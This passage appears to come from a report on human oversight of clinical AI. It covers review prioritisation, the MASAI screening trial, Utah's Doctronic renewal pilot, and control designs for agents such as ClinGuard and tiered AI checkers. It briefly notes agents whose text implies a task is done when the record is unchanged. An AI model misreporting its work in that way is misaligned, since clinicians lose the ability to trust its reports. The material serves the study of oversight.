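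The framework separates a task from its oversight. In one of its examples, the task includes both an AI tool marking possible bleeding on a head scan and a radiologist interpreting the scan and making the diagnosis. For oversight, a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses and a clinical safety officer watches for drift. They have software that records diagnoses and flags possible mistakes, and time set aside for the work.

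Gaube and colleagues then distinguish at least three levels of oversight:

- Real-time oversight corrects or stops a single output before it does harm, as when a radiologist fixes an error in an AI-written report.
- Systemic oversight looks at many outputs together and changes the tool, the staff's work or the organisation. For example, a developer might find drift and retrain the model.
- Compliance oversight enforces laws and contracts, as when a hospital's compliance officer uses patients' reports to require retraining.

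If the scribe makes more mistakes with some patients, each GP can correct notes in real time, but only systemic oversight is likely to reveal the pattern. The practice could then stop using the scribe for consultations with those patients until the vendor improves it. If the contract promised equal accuracy, a compliance officer could hold the vendor to it.

The framework also sets out three goals. The least demanding is for a person to take over when the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence. The next is for the person to detect errors and decide whether to override them. The most demanding is for the person and the AI to perform better together than either does alone, which requires the person to reject bad output and accept good output. The physicians in the 2024 trial did not meet this last goal, because the model did better without them. A hospital that buys a tool to improve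 diagnoses needs to test for that joint improvement, not just count the errors its clinicians catch.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* is a proposal, and its authors acknowledge that researchers do not yet understand what makes oversight effective. Its main practical advantage is that it assigns each kind of error to someone who has a chance of seeing it. It doesn't reduce the staff time oversight takes. The senior radiologist has to fit her audits into her working day, and unless the hospital reduces her other duties, she will be as short of time as the colleagues she is checking.

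## Reviewing some outputs instead of all

A hospital that can't check every AI output has to choose which ones to check. Often nobody chooses deliberately, and a physician reads from the top of the inbox until the shift ends. Bignami, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Innovation and Control*, accept that human oversight of every output isn't always practical or necessary, and suggest matching oversight to the harm an error could do to the patient. Potential harm is a good place to start, but a hospital also needs to know how likely an error is, whether a reviewer would notice it, and how long the review takes.

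### Where a minute of review does most good

A simple rule combines all four:

priority = (chance of error × chance the reviewer catches it × harm if missed) ÷ review minutes

The part in brackets is the harm that one review prevents on average, so dividing it by the minutes the review takes gives the harm prevented per minute. The reviewer starts with the highest-ranked output and works down until time runs out.

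As an example with invented figures, suppose a physician has 60 minutes for review and 70 AI outputs waiting. Clinicians at the hospital have scored the harm from each kind of error, from 1 for a nuisance to 50 for a serious injury.

| Output | Number | Chance of error | Chance of catching it | Harm if missed | Minutes each | Harm prevented per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge medication list | 10 | 5% | 60% | 50 | 4 | 0.375 |
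| Reply to a patient | 40 | 4% | 35% | 10 | 1 | 0.14 |
| Visit note | 20 | 20% | 50% | 1 | 3 | 0.033 |

Reviewing everything would take 140 minutes. Under the rule, the physician checks all ten medication lists and 20 of the replies, which prevents 17.8 points of harm on average. If she spent the hour reviewing randomly chosen outputs, she would prevent about 9.7.

Under this rule, reviewers read none of the visit notes, although the notes contain about two-thirds of the errors. That is the right choice only if the notes deserve their harm score of 1. If the next physician might base a treatment on the note, that score is too low.

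A dangerous output can also rank low for review because the reviewer is unlikely to catch the error. In the earlier example of the newborn's discharge summary, a physician with only the chart could not discover that the father struggled with the feeding tube. The summary would get a low priority even though the risk to the baby is high, and the hospital would have to ask the night nurse instead.

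The rule works badly if the error rates are wrong, which is especially likely if they come from the tool's own estimates. Suppose the drafting tool estimates a 0.4% chance of an error in a medication list when the real chance is 5%. The lists then fall to the bottom of the ranking, just below the notes. The physician spends 40 minutes on replies and 18 on six notes, and prevents only 6.2 points of harm, less than if she had chosen at random. Nobody discovers that the estimate is wrong, because nobody reads the medication lists.

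### Software that learns when to ask

A medication list with two drugs is safer than one with fifteen, but the table treats all lists alike. Methods known as learning to defer make the choice case by case. The software trains on past cases for which the model's answer, the clinician's answer and the correct answer are all known. For a new case, it estimates how likely the model and the clinician each are to be wrong, and gives the case to whichever is likely to do better. The clinician who receives a deferred case usually makes the decision rather than reviewing the model's answer.

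If clinicians can review only a limited number of cases, the software has to send them the ones where they improve most on the model, which aren't always the ones where the model is least certain. Suppose the model has a 30% chance of misreading one scan and a radiologist has a 28% chance. On a second scan, the model has a 10% chance of being wrong and the radiologist 1%. Sending the radiologist the first scan, where the model is less certain, would reduce the chance of error by two percentage points, while sending the second would reduce it by nine. If radiologists had time for 100 of 1,000 scans, the software would rank all 1,000 by this reduction and send the top 100.

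*The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) considers how to divide a fixed amount of physicians' effort among cases. The researchers tested this on retinal photographs, which doctors grade for diabetic eye disease, and found that even simple rules for dividing the work improved accuracy. They stress that the result depends on estimating both the algorithm's and the doctors' errors for each image.

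Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2023) tested a system called CoDoC in a study in *Nature Medicine*. CoDoC uses the diagnostic model's confidence score rather than the image, and learns from past cases at which scores the model does better than clinicians. On data from UK breast screening, where two readers normally examine each mammogram and a further opinion settles disagreements, CoDoC cut false alarms by 25% without missing more cancers. It also reduced clinicians' workload by 66%. On chest X-rays for tuberculosis, it cut false alarms by 5% to 15% with three of the five commercial models tested.

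These figures are impressive, but the researchers calculated them from stored readings that radiologists had made while seeing the usual mix of cases. Radiologists who read only the one-third of mammograms that a computer classifies as difficult might become more suspicious or more tired. Limiting the average workload also doesn't prevent the difficult cases from all arriving on the same morning.

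### One reader or two in breast screening

The best test of selective review in practice is MASAI, a randomised trial in the Swedish breast screening programme. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Sweden, and the trial tested whether AI could decide which mammograms needed a second reading.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software scored each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk images. One radiologist read each examination scored 1 to 9, and two read each examination scored 10.

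Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* on the workload and the cancers detected, and Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported the final result in *The Lancet*.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
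| False alarms | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |

Radiologists made 44% fewer readings with AI and found 29% more cancers. Finding more cancers isn't necessarily a benefit, since some grow so slowly that they would never have caused trouble. The final result was therefore about interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a normal screen and before the next one is due. Interval cancers tend to be more dangerous, and they include cancers that the readers missed.

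The researchers decided in advance that the AI arrangement would count as no worse if they could rule out a rise of more than 20% in interval cancers. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a margin of error from 35% lower to 18% higher. The arrangement narrowly met this standard, but the trial doesn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

MASAI is strong evidence that a hospital can safely remove the second reading of a low-risk mammogram, but not that it can remove the first. The trial also can't separate the benefit of choosing the right number of readers from the benefit of the marks on the images, and the marks may explain many of the extra cancers detected. It used one AI system in one region of Sweden, with radiologists experienced in screening. The workload figure counts readings rather than minutes, and a difficult mammogram takes longer to read than an easy one.

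### What a clean sample proves

In breast screening, later diagnoses reveal many of the cancers that readers missed. Most AI drafts have no such follow-up, so a hospital has to check a random sample of outputs to find errors. A reviewer who checks only the highest-ranked outputs learns nothing about the others.

If the reviewer checks n outputs and finds no errors, the tool's true error rate is below about 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence. When the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n outputs is (1 − p)^n. This chance is 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and it is smaller when p is higher.

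| Outputs checked, no errors found | True error rate could be as high as | Errors possible in 10,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 120 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

Finding no errors in 250 checked outputs is still compatible with 120 errors in the next 10,000. Whether a hospital could tolerate that many depends on the type of error, since misspelled street names do far less harm than wrong doses of methotrexate.

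These limits assume that the reviewer notices every error. If reviewers catch only a third, as the physicians reading faulty drafts did in Biro's experiment, the true error rate could be three times the limit, or 3.6% after 250 clean checks. Auditors therefore need more time per output than reviewers doing routine checks, and preferably shouldn't be the people who approved the outputs.

Random checks take staff time away from ranked checks, which prevent more harm per minute. The physician with 60 minutes might spend 50 on the highest-ranked outputs and 10 on a random sample of the rest. If the tool's estimates of its errors in medication lists were far too low, the random checks would eventually reveal it.

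### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah's pilot with Doctronic uses several of these methods together. The software refers doubtful renewals to a physician, and the state planned to replace full review with sampling in stages. The signed terms, published as Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), set out three phases:

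- For the first 250 patients, physicians review every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
- For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every renewal after the software has issued it.
- From then on, physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month, with a closer look at referred cases every quarter.

The state has since tightened the first step. Under the current terms, described in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications moves to the second phase separately, once 250 prescriptions in that group have been filled and the office has approved the move. The office has removed two drugs from the list, flecainide (for irregular heartbeats) and butalbital (for headaches).

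Counting each group separately lets physicians rule out much lower error rates in each one. Suppose blood thinners had made up 12 of the first 250 renewals. Even if physicians had found no errors in those 12, the error rate for blood thinners could have been over 20%. With 250 blood thinner renewals checked and no errors found, the upper limit falls to 1.2%. Separate counts also take more physician time. The agreement sorts the drugs into at least nine classes, and if these are the groups, the first phase needs at least 2,250 reviews instead of 250. At five minutes each, that is nearly 190 hours rather than 21.

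The physicians could still use that time better by doing more reviews for some groups than for others. The list includes vitamin D as well as apixaban and rivaroxaban, two blood thinners that can cause serious bleeding. Under the ranking rule, the physicians would spend far more of their time on the blood thinners.

Physicians questioned 9% of the renewals that the software recommended in the first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* adds that a second physician reviewed the disputed cases. For 97% of all recommended renewals, at least one physician found the renewal appropriate, and for the other 3%, neither did. At that rate, 10,000 automatic renewals would include about 300 that two physicians would have questioned.

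The 97% figure is also somewhat inflated. If the second physician saw only the cases that the first had questioned, the second review could raise the approval rate but not lower it, even though the second physician might have rejected some renewals that the first approved. In slides titled *State of Utah's Healthcare AI*, the state told its medical board that physicians agree with the software as often as they agree with each other. That is a fair standard for a routine decision, but two physicians can agree because both missed the same problem.

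A renewal that a physician questions may still be harmless. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it knew of no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with physicians as carrying no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk. Outside testers who deliberately tried to misuse the system found weaknesses, though the office thought typical users were unlikely to come to harm. The office didn't yet have robust evidence of benefits.

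The software is cautious overall. The physicians judged that about nine in every 100 requests led to an unnecessary referral, and about two led to a recommended renewal that neither physician accepted. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more. This would save physicians' time, but the earlier reviews would no longer describe the software in use, so the count of 250 should start again.

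Nearly all of this evidence comes from Doctronic, whose own physicians did the reviews. The state has started an independent evaluation. The pilot was still in its first phase after seven months.

#### When review may stop

The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often physicians agree with the software, but doesn't set a minimum rate. Utah's AI office says a clinical pilot ordinarily has to meet a numeric agreement rate before physicians review fewer outputs. Without a published figure for Doctronic, nobody outside the office can tell whether 91% or 97% would be enough.

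Utah has set clearer conditions for a newer pilot, in which software from Nolla Health prescribes acne creams and gels. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), two physicians review every prescription at first. To reach the next phase, the software must agree with them in at least 95% of cases and never miss a "hard stop", a reason the patient must not have the drug. In the last phase, physicians review a sample of at least 10% of prescriptions.

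The strength of the second condition depends on how many patients in the test had a hard stop. If 300 people used the software and only 20 of them should have been refused, the software could refuse all 20 and still miss as many as 14% of such patients in future. Nolla could settle this more quickly by adding invented patients who are pregnant or otherwise ineligible.

The final phase of the Doctronic agreement sets the sample as a percentage, but the strength of an audit depends mainly on the number of cases checked. If the software renews 200 prescriptions in a month, a 5% sample contains ten, and ten checks without an error are compatible with a true error rate as high as about 26%. If it renews 20,000, the same percentage means 1,000 checks, which lowers that limit to 0.3% if none finds an error. Requiring a minimum number of checks for each drug group instead of a percentage would protect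 patients better when volumes are low and take less of physicians' time when they are high.

Sources also conflict on the second phase. Doctronic told Fierce Healthcare that it will check 10% of cases in that phase, but the signed agreement requires physicians to review every renewal for 1,000 patients. At 10%, they would review renewals for only about 100 of those patients.

#### The board's objection

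The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked for the pilot to stop in a letter of 20 April. It argued that every refill requires a clinical decision, because a patient may have new side effects, may be taking another drug that interacts with the first, or may no longer benefit. The American College of Physicians (2026) later wrote to the board with its own concerns, and the campaign group Public Citizen (2026) supported a suspension.

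The state refused the board's request the day after the board wrote. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials said that a physician was reviewing every renewal and that the pilot therefore already met the standard of care. They also said that the software's questions cover side effects, interactions, allergies and whether the drug still works, and that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch.

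This was a good reason not to suspend the first phase, but the board's worry applies mostly to what comes after it. Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs the board, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026) that he often finds patients' circumstances have changed after six months. "Just because something was prescribed before does not mean it's appropriate now," he said. His example was a patient on blood thinners who develops a stomach ulcer. The software can ask about symptoms, but a patient may not recognise the early signs of bleeding. A physician who reviews only the chat record would miss the bleeding too, so even reviewing every case doesn't entirely answer Smith's objection.

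Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, told the same newspaper that Utah should have demanded data on refills before launch, though he isn't opposed to AI prescribing. Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, is more favourable. In *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, she describes the staged reviews and automatic referrals as meaningful safeguards and points to the shortage of doctors in rural areas. The state lists her as a member of its healthcare AI advisory group.

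Many physicians already renew prescriptions without seeing the patient, as Doctronic notes in its proposal. A fair test would compare the software with those hurried renewals, and with what happens when patients run out of medicine while waiting for a renewal. The pilot has no such comparison group. The agreement's first term was due to end in October 2026, and the state must make a new decision to extend it.

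### Testing AI as if no expert will check it

Utah began with physicians checking everything and planned to withdraw them gradually. Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, would require evidence from the start that the software works without them. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* summarises his argument. Like other critics of clinician review, he thinks most clinicians lack the time or expertise for it. A tool that is safe only with careful expert review will therefore be unsafe in many of the places that use it.

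Price proposes that developers test their tools with minimal clinician oversight, as if the tools were meant for a clinic with little medical expertise. Once a tool is on the market, experts would audit random samples of its work. While clinicians stay in the loop, he wants hospitals to give them clear, limited tasks, with training and support.

The proposal would measure what the tool can do alone, so a hospital could see how much a reviewer adds. It would also prevent a vendor from relying on a busy physician to make up for a weak product. It could help most where patients would otherwise see nobody, since a tool that needs an expert beside it is of little use there.

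Rare harms are the hardest problem for such a test. To show with 95% confidence that a tool causes a serious injury less than once in 10,000 cases, testers would need about 30,000 cases without one. Utah's original plan was to review 1,250 patients individually. Even if those reviews had found no errors, the true rate could have been as high as 24 in 10,000 at the same confidence level. Price could fairly reply that clinicians' reviews don't reliably prevent rare harms either, and that nobody has tested physicians to this standard. But a fault in widely used software can affect thousands of patients before a spot check finds it, whereas a physician's rare mistake usually affects only one.

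A tool can pass its test and then fail with patients unlike those it was tested on. Price cites an algorithm for detecting pneumonia on X-rays that worked well at the hospital where researchers developed it but failed elsewhere, because it had learned to recognise features of the hospital rather than of the disease. He notes that the racial make-up of the data was disclosed for fewer than 5% of the AI systems the FDA approved between 2012 and 2020. Testing on more patients helps only if the test includes enough patients from each group. If a test of 5,000 patients finds no errors, a group that makes up 2% of them contributes only 100 patients, and the error rate for that group could still be 3%. Spot checks after launch have the same limitation unless auditors sample more patients from small groups.

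The third objection is that clinicians who no longer do a task may lose the skill to do it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopy at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors working without the AI found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations before it was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, and changes in patients or workload might explain part of the fall. Still, the result should worry anyone who plans to rely on spot checks, because auditors need the skill that clinicians may be losing.

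Physicians especially need to stay in practice for the cases that software refers to them. If Doctronic's software handled all the routine renewals, its physicians would see mostly patients with complications or conflicting records, and few ordinary cases to compare them with. A hospital could keep its clinicians in practice by giving them a share of ordinary cases to handle unaided, though this would use up some of the time the software saves.

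## Oversight designs for AI agents

An AI agent may complete several steps before anyone checks its work, and each step can depend on the one before. An early error can therefore spread, whereas an error in a draft stays there until someone signs it. Suppose an agent mistakes last month's kidney test for today's. It lowers the dose of an antibiotic, notifies the pharmacy, cancels a repeat blood test and updates the medication list for the family doctor. A physician who notices the wrong dose that evening must also find and undo the other three changes.

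Small error rates also add up. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will complete a ten-step task without an error only about 82% of the time (0.98^10).

*ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) warns that an agent's text can imply that a task is complete when nothing in the record has changed. A hospital that reviews only the agent's text will miss this, so it also has to check whether the record changed.

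### One medication change, step by step

Most designs for controlling agents cover some of the steps between an agent's proposal and a change in the record. Suppose the woman with pneumonia is taking the antibiotic levofloxacin, 750 mg once a day. Her kidneys, which clear the drug, are getting worse, and their filtering rate was 35 ml a minute on this morning's blood test. At that rate the standard dose is 750 mg every other day. An agent that monitors laboratory results proposes switching her to that dose.

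1. Identify the agent. It signs in with its own credentials, which link it to a version and a named owner in the hospital's AI inventory. If it used the physician's login, the audit log would show that she had changed the order.
2. Check its permission. This agent may propose new antibiotic doses on this ward. It may not sign them, and it can't touch orders for blood thinners.
3. Apply fixed rules. Ordinary software, with no language model in it, checks that the blood test is this patient's and from today, that the new dose is in the hospital's dosing table, and that nobody has changed the order since the agent read it. If a check fails, the software blocks the proposal or returns it for correction.
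4. Ask a human if needed. A new dose requires a physician's approval, so she sees the old order, the new order and the kidney result together. A reminder to weigh the patient could go ahead without her.
5. Act. The software makes exactly the change she approved, and makes it once, even if her approval arrives twice.
6. Log it. The record shows what the agent read and proposed, which rules the software applied, who approved the change and whether the pharmacy confirmed it.
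7. Allow reversal. The physician or the pharmacist can restore the old order.

Only the physician's approval takes much human time, and waiting for it can affect the patient because the old order stays in force until she responds. If the next dose is due at 8 p.m. and she is busy until 9 p.m., the patient gets that dose a day too early. The request therefore needs a deadline and a second person to ask, such as the ward pharmacist.

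Some actions can be reversed only for a limited time. Software can restore a medication order, for example, but it can't take back a tablet the patient has swallowed. Hospitals can therefore reasonably place a human check before the first step that nobody can undo. Steps that are easy to undo can often be checked later, in an audit.

### Fixed rules outside the agent

ClinGuard, a design from Duke University, covers nearly all of this path. The agent can only propose actions. Separate software, which Wu and colleagues call the sentinel, can carry them out and applies versioned rules written by people. The rules stay the same if the hospital replaces the agent with a newer model.

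The sentinel checks, in order, whether the agent may use the data, whether every claim points to a source in the record, and whether the hospital's and the insurer's policies allow the step. It then checks that the proposal is complete and consistent, and finally assesses its risk and determines who must sign it. The sentinel approves the proposal, returns it for revision, blocks it or escalates it to a person.

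High-risk clinical orders, such as a new levofloxacin dose, remain drafts until an authorised clinician signs them. For other tasks, the hospital grants the agent one of three levels of autonomy. At level 0, the agent drafts actions in the background, but none are carried out. At level 1, a person approves each action. At level 2, the agent acts alone, but only on defined, low-risk administrative tasks. If near-misses or delays increase, the software automatically lowers the level and sends the remaining work to staff.

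An approval rate of 100% can also trigger a review, because a check that never rejects a proposal may no longer be working. Hospitals could apply the same rule to physicians who approve every proposal.

The log is designed to reveal tampering. Each entry includes a hash, a short code calculated from the entry before it. If someone alters an old entry, the codes no longer match. A person with enough access could still replace the whole log and the tool that verifies it, so Wu and colleagues want hospitals to regularly give the latest code to an outside party.

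The researchers tested ClinGuard on invented patients and on past records from MIMIC-IV, a research dataset of admissions to a Boston hospital. They took 300 proposals from an agent and inserted five kinds of fault into each, such as an invented policy number or an out-of-date view of the chart. A fault counted as caught only if the right rule fired on the faulty version and not on the original. The sentinel caught 91.1% of the 1,000 faults for invented patients and 87.4% of the 500 for past records. The automated checks took about a tenth of a second in transactions that lasted roughly 25 seconds.

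Most of the faults the sentinel missed in the invented records were missing prerequisites, of which it caught only 56.5%. This is partly a quirk of the test, because the required form was also absent from all the original records, so the rule often fired on both the original and the faulty version. A more serious problem is that the researchers derived the faults from the rules. The results show that the rules work as written, but agents may make errors that no rule covers, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge.

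No proposal in the tests reached approval, partly because the records lacked required forms, insurance details and contacts. Real charts have gaps as well. If a hospital's rules stop every proposal with something missing, staff will still have to chase the missing items and will also have to deal with the agent. Wu and colleagues do not claim a proven safety benefit or a reduction in workload.

A planned trial at Duke would measure the system's effect by having hospital units switch to it at randomly chosen times. It would cover patients waiting for a place in a nursing facility, and its main outcomes would be the time until the placement is settled and how often staff have to redo work. Units would start at level 0 and then move to level 1, with a person approving every action that affects anyone outside the system.

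*From Siloed Algorithms to Compliance-First Agentic Platforms* (Dhar, Singh and Manikonda, 2026) reports substantial reductions in turnaround times and documentation work, but these come from a simulation of an invented hospital. All three authors are executives or engineers at Instil-IT, a company in Hyderabad. The simulation did not require anyone to check alerts during a night shift, so its time savings are weak evidence of what would happen on a real ward.

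### A task that stays open

An approved and correctly logged action can still fail if nobody follows it up. *Governed AI-Agent Coordination for Dementia Care* (Medda and Gong, 2026) describes a system designed for people with dementia who live at home and whose care is shared by relatives, family doctors, pharmacists and home carers. The paper cites a US study of patients with fragmented care in which 57% reported at least one coordination problem and 18% reported an adverse event that they attributed to poor coordination.

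Their design keeps a task open until the software verifies that it is complete, another person accepts it, or it meets a defined stopping condition. This builds the earlier rule for staff handoffs into the software.

Suppose an electronic pill dispenser has no record of a woman's evening dose. She may have missed it, or her daughter may have given it by hand, so the agent opens a task with an owner and a deadline and asks the daughter. If the message fails to arrive, the task passes to a named substitute. If the dispenser reports the same event twice, the software still opens only one task.

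A language model plans the steps but cannot approve them. Fixed software checks the patient's consent, the agent's role and the type of action. Consequential actions need a person's signed approval, and the agent may never carry out some actions. It can't change a medication on its own authority, and it can't edit the care plan or the list of people who may receive information. If a patient withdraws permission to share her records with her son, the software blocks any further messages that would send them to him.

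Medda and Gong tested the design on 18 scenarios that they constructed from known coordination failures and policy requirements, without any patient data. The design handled all 18 correctly, while a simple system that reacts to events handled two and an AI planner without memory handled one. The scenarios test the same requirements that the design was built to meet, so the result confirms that the software follows its own rules. The two simpler systems were bound to fail most of the scenarios because they had no way to keep a task open.

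The effect on staff is unknown. Fewer tasks should get lost between organisations, but a task that can't be closed without an answer will keep generating requests for one, often to a family doctor with little time. Better coordination also may not keep patients out of hospital. Medda and Gong cite a review that found, with high certainty, that case management did not reduce hospital admissions among people with dementia.

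### A record of every option

An ordinary language-model agent's written explanation of a decision may leave out the finding that led to it. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this problem in *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* with Decision2Care, an agent for emergency and intensive care that writes no explanations. At each step, a model assigns a probability to every available option, and fixed rules turn the probabilities into actions. For example, the software takes the most probable action, and it orders a test if the probability that the patient needs it is at least 0.5. It logs the question, the information available, the probabilities and the rule.

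One test patient had pain in the upper right abdomen. From the history alone, Decision2Care put the probability of an inflamed gallbladder at 0.89, although the patient no longer had a gallbladder. It put the probability of a blood clot in the lung, the correct diagnosis, at 0.05. That probability rose to 0.45 after an abdominal scan and 0.96 after a chest scan. A reviewer can see both the early mistake and the result that corrected it.

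Because each work-up takes about two seconds, a reviewer can also remove a result and run the case again. When Bao and colleagues removed two enzyme tests, the agent's accuracy in patients with pancreatitis fell by 54 percentage points, but removing the imaging reports did not change it. Rerunning cases this way gives better evidence of what the agent relied on than its own explanation does.

The researchers tested Decision2Care on 546 past emergency admissions covering 12 diseases, also from MIMIC-IV, so none of its orders reached a patient. It made the right diagnosis in 86.5% of cases, compared with 86.1% to 91.7% for three language-model agents that each took more than 90 seconds. It did worse than all three in heart failure, at 64.6% against roughly 80%. Reviewers judged that its drug orders followed guidelines more often than the care documented on the patient's first day did. That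 is encouraging, but physicians sometimes depart from guidelines for good reasons they don't write down.

The study assigns no clinician to approve each order. If a hospital assigned one, the full log would be too long for routine use. Decision2Care answered an average of 233 questions per case, so a physician who spent five seconds on each would need over 19 minutes per case. A detailed log is more useful for investigating an error or reviewing a case that someone already doubts.

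Decision2Care's probabilities could help a hospital choose which cases a physician reviews. The system was right 98.5% of the time in the 49.3% of admissions where it was most confident. It made four errors among those roughly 269 patients and about 70 among the other 277. A physician who reviewed only the less confident half would see roughly 95% of the errors. If the same pattern held for new patients, this would halve the number of reviews while missing fairly few errors. The physician would not see the four confident errors, each of which the researchers traced to a single imaging report.

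### The AI takes the history and a physician decides later

A hospital can also bar the agent from making decisions. AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a Google system that interviews patients by text. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett et al., 2025) describes a restricted version, guardrailed AMIE, which asks about symptoms and history but must not give the patient a diagnosis or personal medical advice. A separate AI agent screens each reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contain advice.

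After the interview, the system writes a clinical note and a draft message with a proposed diagnosis and plan. A physician reads them alongside the transcript, edits them, and either sends the message or arranges to follow up with the patient. The physician has full authority over the decision but doesn't have to attend the interview, and can review several cases together at a quieter time.

Vedadi and colleagues tested the system with actors who played patients in 60 scenarios. For comparison, early-career physicians and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants interviewed the same actors under the same restrictions. Experienced physicians then reviewed every case without knowing who or what had done the interview.

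Reviewing a guardrailed AMIE case took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation. At that rate, a physician could review five cases in the time three 20-minute consultations take. However, the consultation times came from an earlier study. The saving over an ordinary visit could also be smaller, because many people type more slowly than they talk. The reviewers found the work demanding, and the AI's notes took slightly longer to review than those written by humans because they were longer.

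The system's first-choice diagnosis was right in 81.7% of scenarios, well ahead of both human groups. Those groups were doing an unfamiliar task without training, and Vedadi and colleagues warn that the study probably underestimates clinicians. The results of physician review matter more for oversight. The reviewing physicians approved the AI's message, with or without edits, in 56 of the 60 scenarios. Independent physicians who compared the diagnoses before and after editing found that the edits improved them in four scenarios and made them worse in 13.

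Review still had some value. Physicians corrected details the system had made up or got wrong, and often added a missing test or a more urgent referral. In one case the system had missed the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so considered an inflamed gallbladder less likely. But the independent physicians approved of the reviewer's final decision in only half of the cases. When they disapproved, it was usually because they thought the notes needed different editing. Some of this may be disagreement between physicians about what a good note contains. Still, as in Biro's experiment with drafted replies, a plan was not necessarily correct after a physician had edited it.

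In interviews, some reviewers said they wanted more ways to contact the patient directly. Direct contact matters because a physician who reads the note in the evening can't examine someone who described chest pain in the morning. A clinic would need to send such patients to urgent care without waiting for the review.

#### AMIE with real patients

AMIE has also interviewed real patients under live supervision. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, studied 100 adults who chatted with it up to five days before an urgent care appointment at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. This version did tell patients about possible diagnoses that they could discuss at the appointment. A physician watched every chat over a video call and could stop it if the patient was in danger or distress, if the conversation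 might cause harm, or if the patient asked.

The supervising physicians did not have to stop any of the 100 chats, but the true rate of dangerous conversations could still be as high as 3%, by the same calculation that applies to a clean sample of drafts. The study also excluded patients who needed emergency care, were pregnant, had a mental health complaint or did not speak English as their main language. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases. Physicians who did not know which plans were AMIE's rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and better value for money than AMIE's.

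In Brodeur and colleagues' study of AMIE, live supervision took more physician time than it saved. A physician watched each patient's whole chat with AMIE and then corrected any errors with the patient, who still had a normal appointment with someone else. This was a sensible precaution because the researchers were testing whether AMIE was safe enough to study further. But the result doesn't show that a physician could safely read the transcript later instead, because in the study someone was always there to correct a misunderstanding straight away.

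### AI systems that check other AI systems

If physicians don't have time to check every agent, other AI systems might do some of the checking. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, propose arranging these systems in tiers, like hospital staff. For each case, the software assigns up to three agents to the first tier, two to the second and one to the third. Each agent is a language model instructed to act as, for example, a nurse, a pharmacist or a cardiologist.

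Each agent rates the risk and its own confidence, and recommends whether to escalate the case. Any one agent can start an escalation, but the tier above can refuse it and send the case back. Another agent then combines the assessments into a final decision. The system can also request a human clinician. In tests, it mostly did so for cases it rated high-risk, even when the agents were confident. This seems a sound principle, but staff would get more requests when patients are sicker and staff have the least time.

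Kim and colleagues compared the system with single models and other groups of agents on five sets of test questions. It scored best on at least four of them. In a set of triage dilemmas, it chose the expected answer 62.0% of the time, compared with 57.1% for the best alternatives and 53.2% for a single model without special instructions. The expected answer matched a stated value, such as fairness, so the score doesn't measure whether patients would get the right treatment. None of the five tests required an agent to stop another agent from changing a record.

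Six doctors also assessed the system's work on 20 triage scenarios. With feedback from doctors, its accuracy rose from 40% to 60%, or from eight correct answers to 12 if the figures cover all 20. The doctors agreed moderately well on whether the system was right to ask for human help (0.61, where 1 means full agreement). They agreed poorly on whether its recommendations were appropriate (0.26) and not at all on whether it had dealt with the main safety risks (−0.10). If doctors can't agree on which recommendations are safe, it is hard to tell whether an AI checker approves only safe ones.

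#### Checkers that make the same mistakes

The main argument for AI checkers is that they scale. Software can check a thousand proposals as thoroughly as ten, at any hour, and hospitals can't hire enough physicians to match that. Even an imperfect checker would catch some errors that a tired physician would miss.

A second or third checker adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first, just as a clinician reviewing a model's diagnoses adds little if both make the same mistakes. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 proposals, 20 of them are wrong, and each AI checker catches 80% of the wrong ones. One checker misses four. If three checkers err independently, all three will almost never miss the same error. But three copies of one model that all miss the same four errors are no better than one checker.

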